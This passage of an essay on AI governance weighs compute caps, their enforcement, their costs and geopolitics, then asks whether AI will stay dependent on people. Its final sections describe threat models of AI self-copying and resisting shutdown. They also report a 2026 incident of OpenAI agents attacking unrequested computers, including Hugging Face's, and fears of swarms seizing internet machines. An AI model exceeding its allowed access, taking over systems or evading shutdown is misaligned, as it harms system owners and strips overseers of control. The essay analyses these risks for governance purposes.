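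A related objection is that training compute measures the wrong thing. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators rely on an outdated belief that larger initial training runs are the main source of new abilities. Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede that the measure is rough. Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer examination. This defence works for a reporting rule, where a mistake leads to some paperwork, but it is weaker for a ban.

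Developers may also learn to train one model across many small sites. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is very unlikely to hide it from the government, because it would probably get caught. This is a good argument about companies, but a government with its own secret programme would have less to fear from law enforcement. Barnett proposes limiting the memory or size of unmonitored groups of chips, which would mean monitoring more people.

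### Who would pay, and who would decide

Any effective cap on compute gives someone the power to decide who may use it. Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge of a small executive council. They admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the current race creates more. The AI Futures Project adds that a fixed share of compute applies equally to every leading company, so a government could not easily use it to punish one it disliked. Case-by-case approval of medium-sized training runs lacks that protection, because officials could approve their friends' projects and delay everyone else's. A monitoring system could also stay in place after the danger that justified it has passed.

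Five American companies already own most of the world's compute, but none of them can stop a university from using its own machines. The proposed agreement would require permanent monitoring of Britain's Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 chips. A cap could also protect today's leading companies, because they would keep their existing models while nobody else could train a rival.

The objection that a halt would forgo AI's benefits is harder to answer. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within ten years. If he is even partly right, a long halt would mean the deaths of many people AI could have saved. Supporters reply that people could still use existing AI for medicine and science, and that losing the other benefits is worth it if continuing development carries a 10 per cent chance of extinction. A pause of a year or two would delay some cures, but the decades-long halt that Scher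 and colleagues contemplate would deny them to a generation. Their case therefore depends on their claim that the danger is large and will take a long time to fix.

Rivals can also catch up with a country that slows down alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries that nobody enforced in other countries might last a couple of years. The AI Futures Project thinks an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have less advanced American models to learn from or steal. But Lifland believes a safe slowdown needs many years, which only an international agreement could provide.

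Such an agreement looks unlikely for now. Alberto reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed Amodei's first essay as a "Cold War playbook". The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while supporting controls on its chips. Concentrated supply still gives any future coalition unusual leverage, as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues, although its author is pessimistic that countries can be persuaded to use it. A serious accident could increase political will, and governments would then find the chips easier to control if they had already been tracking them.

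### Whether AI will stay dependent on people

AI systems need chips, electricity and money, and people still allocate all three. Over a long enough period, this is a fairly strong guarantee that people can stop them. Chips wear out, and replacing them takes factories, mines, power stations and hundreds of thousands of skilled workers. An AI system that lost all human help would lose its hardware within several years unless it could do that work with robots, which is far beyond what robots can do today.

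Over days or weeks, the guarantee is much weaker. A model that runs on 16 H100-equivalents needs about one three-millionth of the estimated stock. Cutting the supply of new chips would not affect it, and people could switch it off only if they knew where it was running. Barnett considers systems that could obtain compute, copy themselves and adapt to attempts at shutdown. He cites a report from the research organisation RAND on extreme responses, such as shutting down the internet, and thinks even these might not work.

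There is early evidence that AI agents can go beyond the compute people have allocated to them. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over large numbers of computers across the internet. He may be wrong, and the agents in the summer still ran on chips that OpenAI could switch off, but a system running on computers it had taken over would not need anyone to give it compute.

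People who can limit compute may also become unwilling to do so. Barnett expects restraint to become harder as companies, armed forces and households come to rely on AI. Lenders have already committed $34.5 billion to Anthropic's chips on the assumption that it will keep paying for them. If a hospital or an electricity grid couldn't operate without an AI system, whoever could shut the system down might reasonably leave it on. Managers could also stop using their control over compute if their companies let AI agents order hardware, choose suppliers and write budgets. A manager who approves whatever an agent recommends still has the legal authority to allocate compute but makes few of the decisions.
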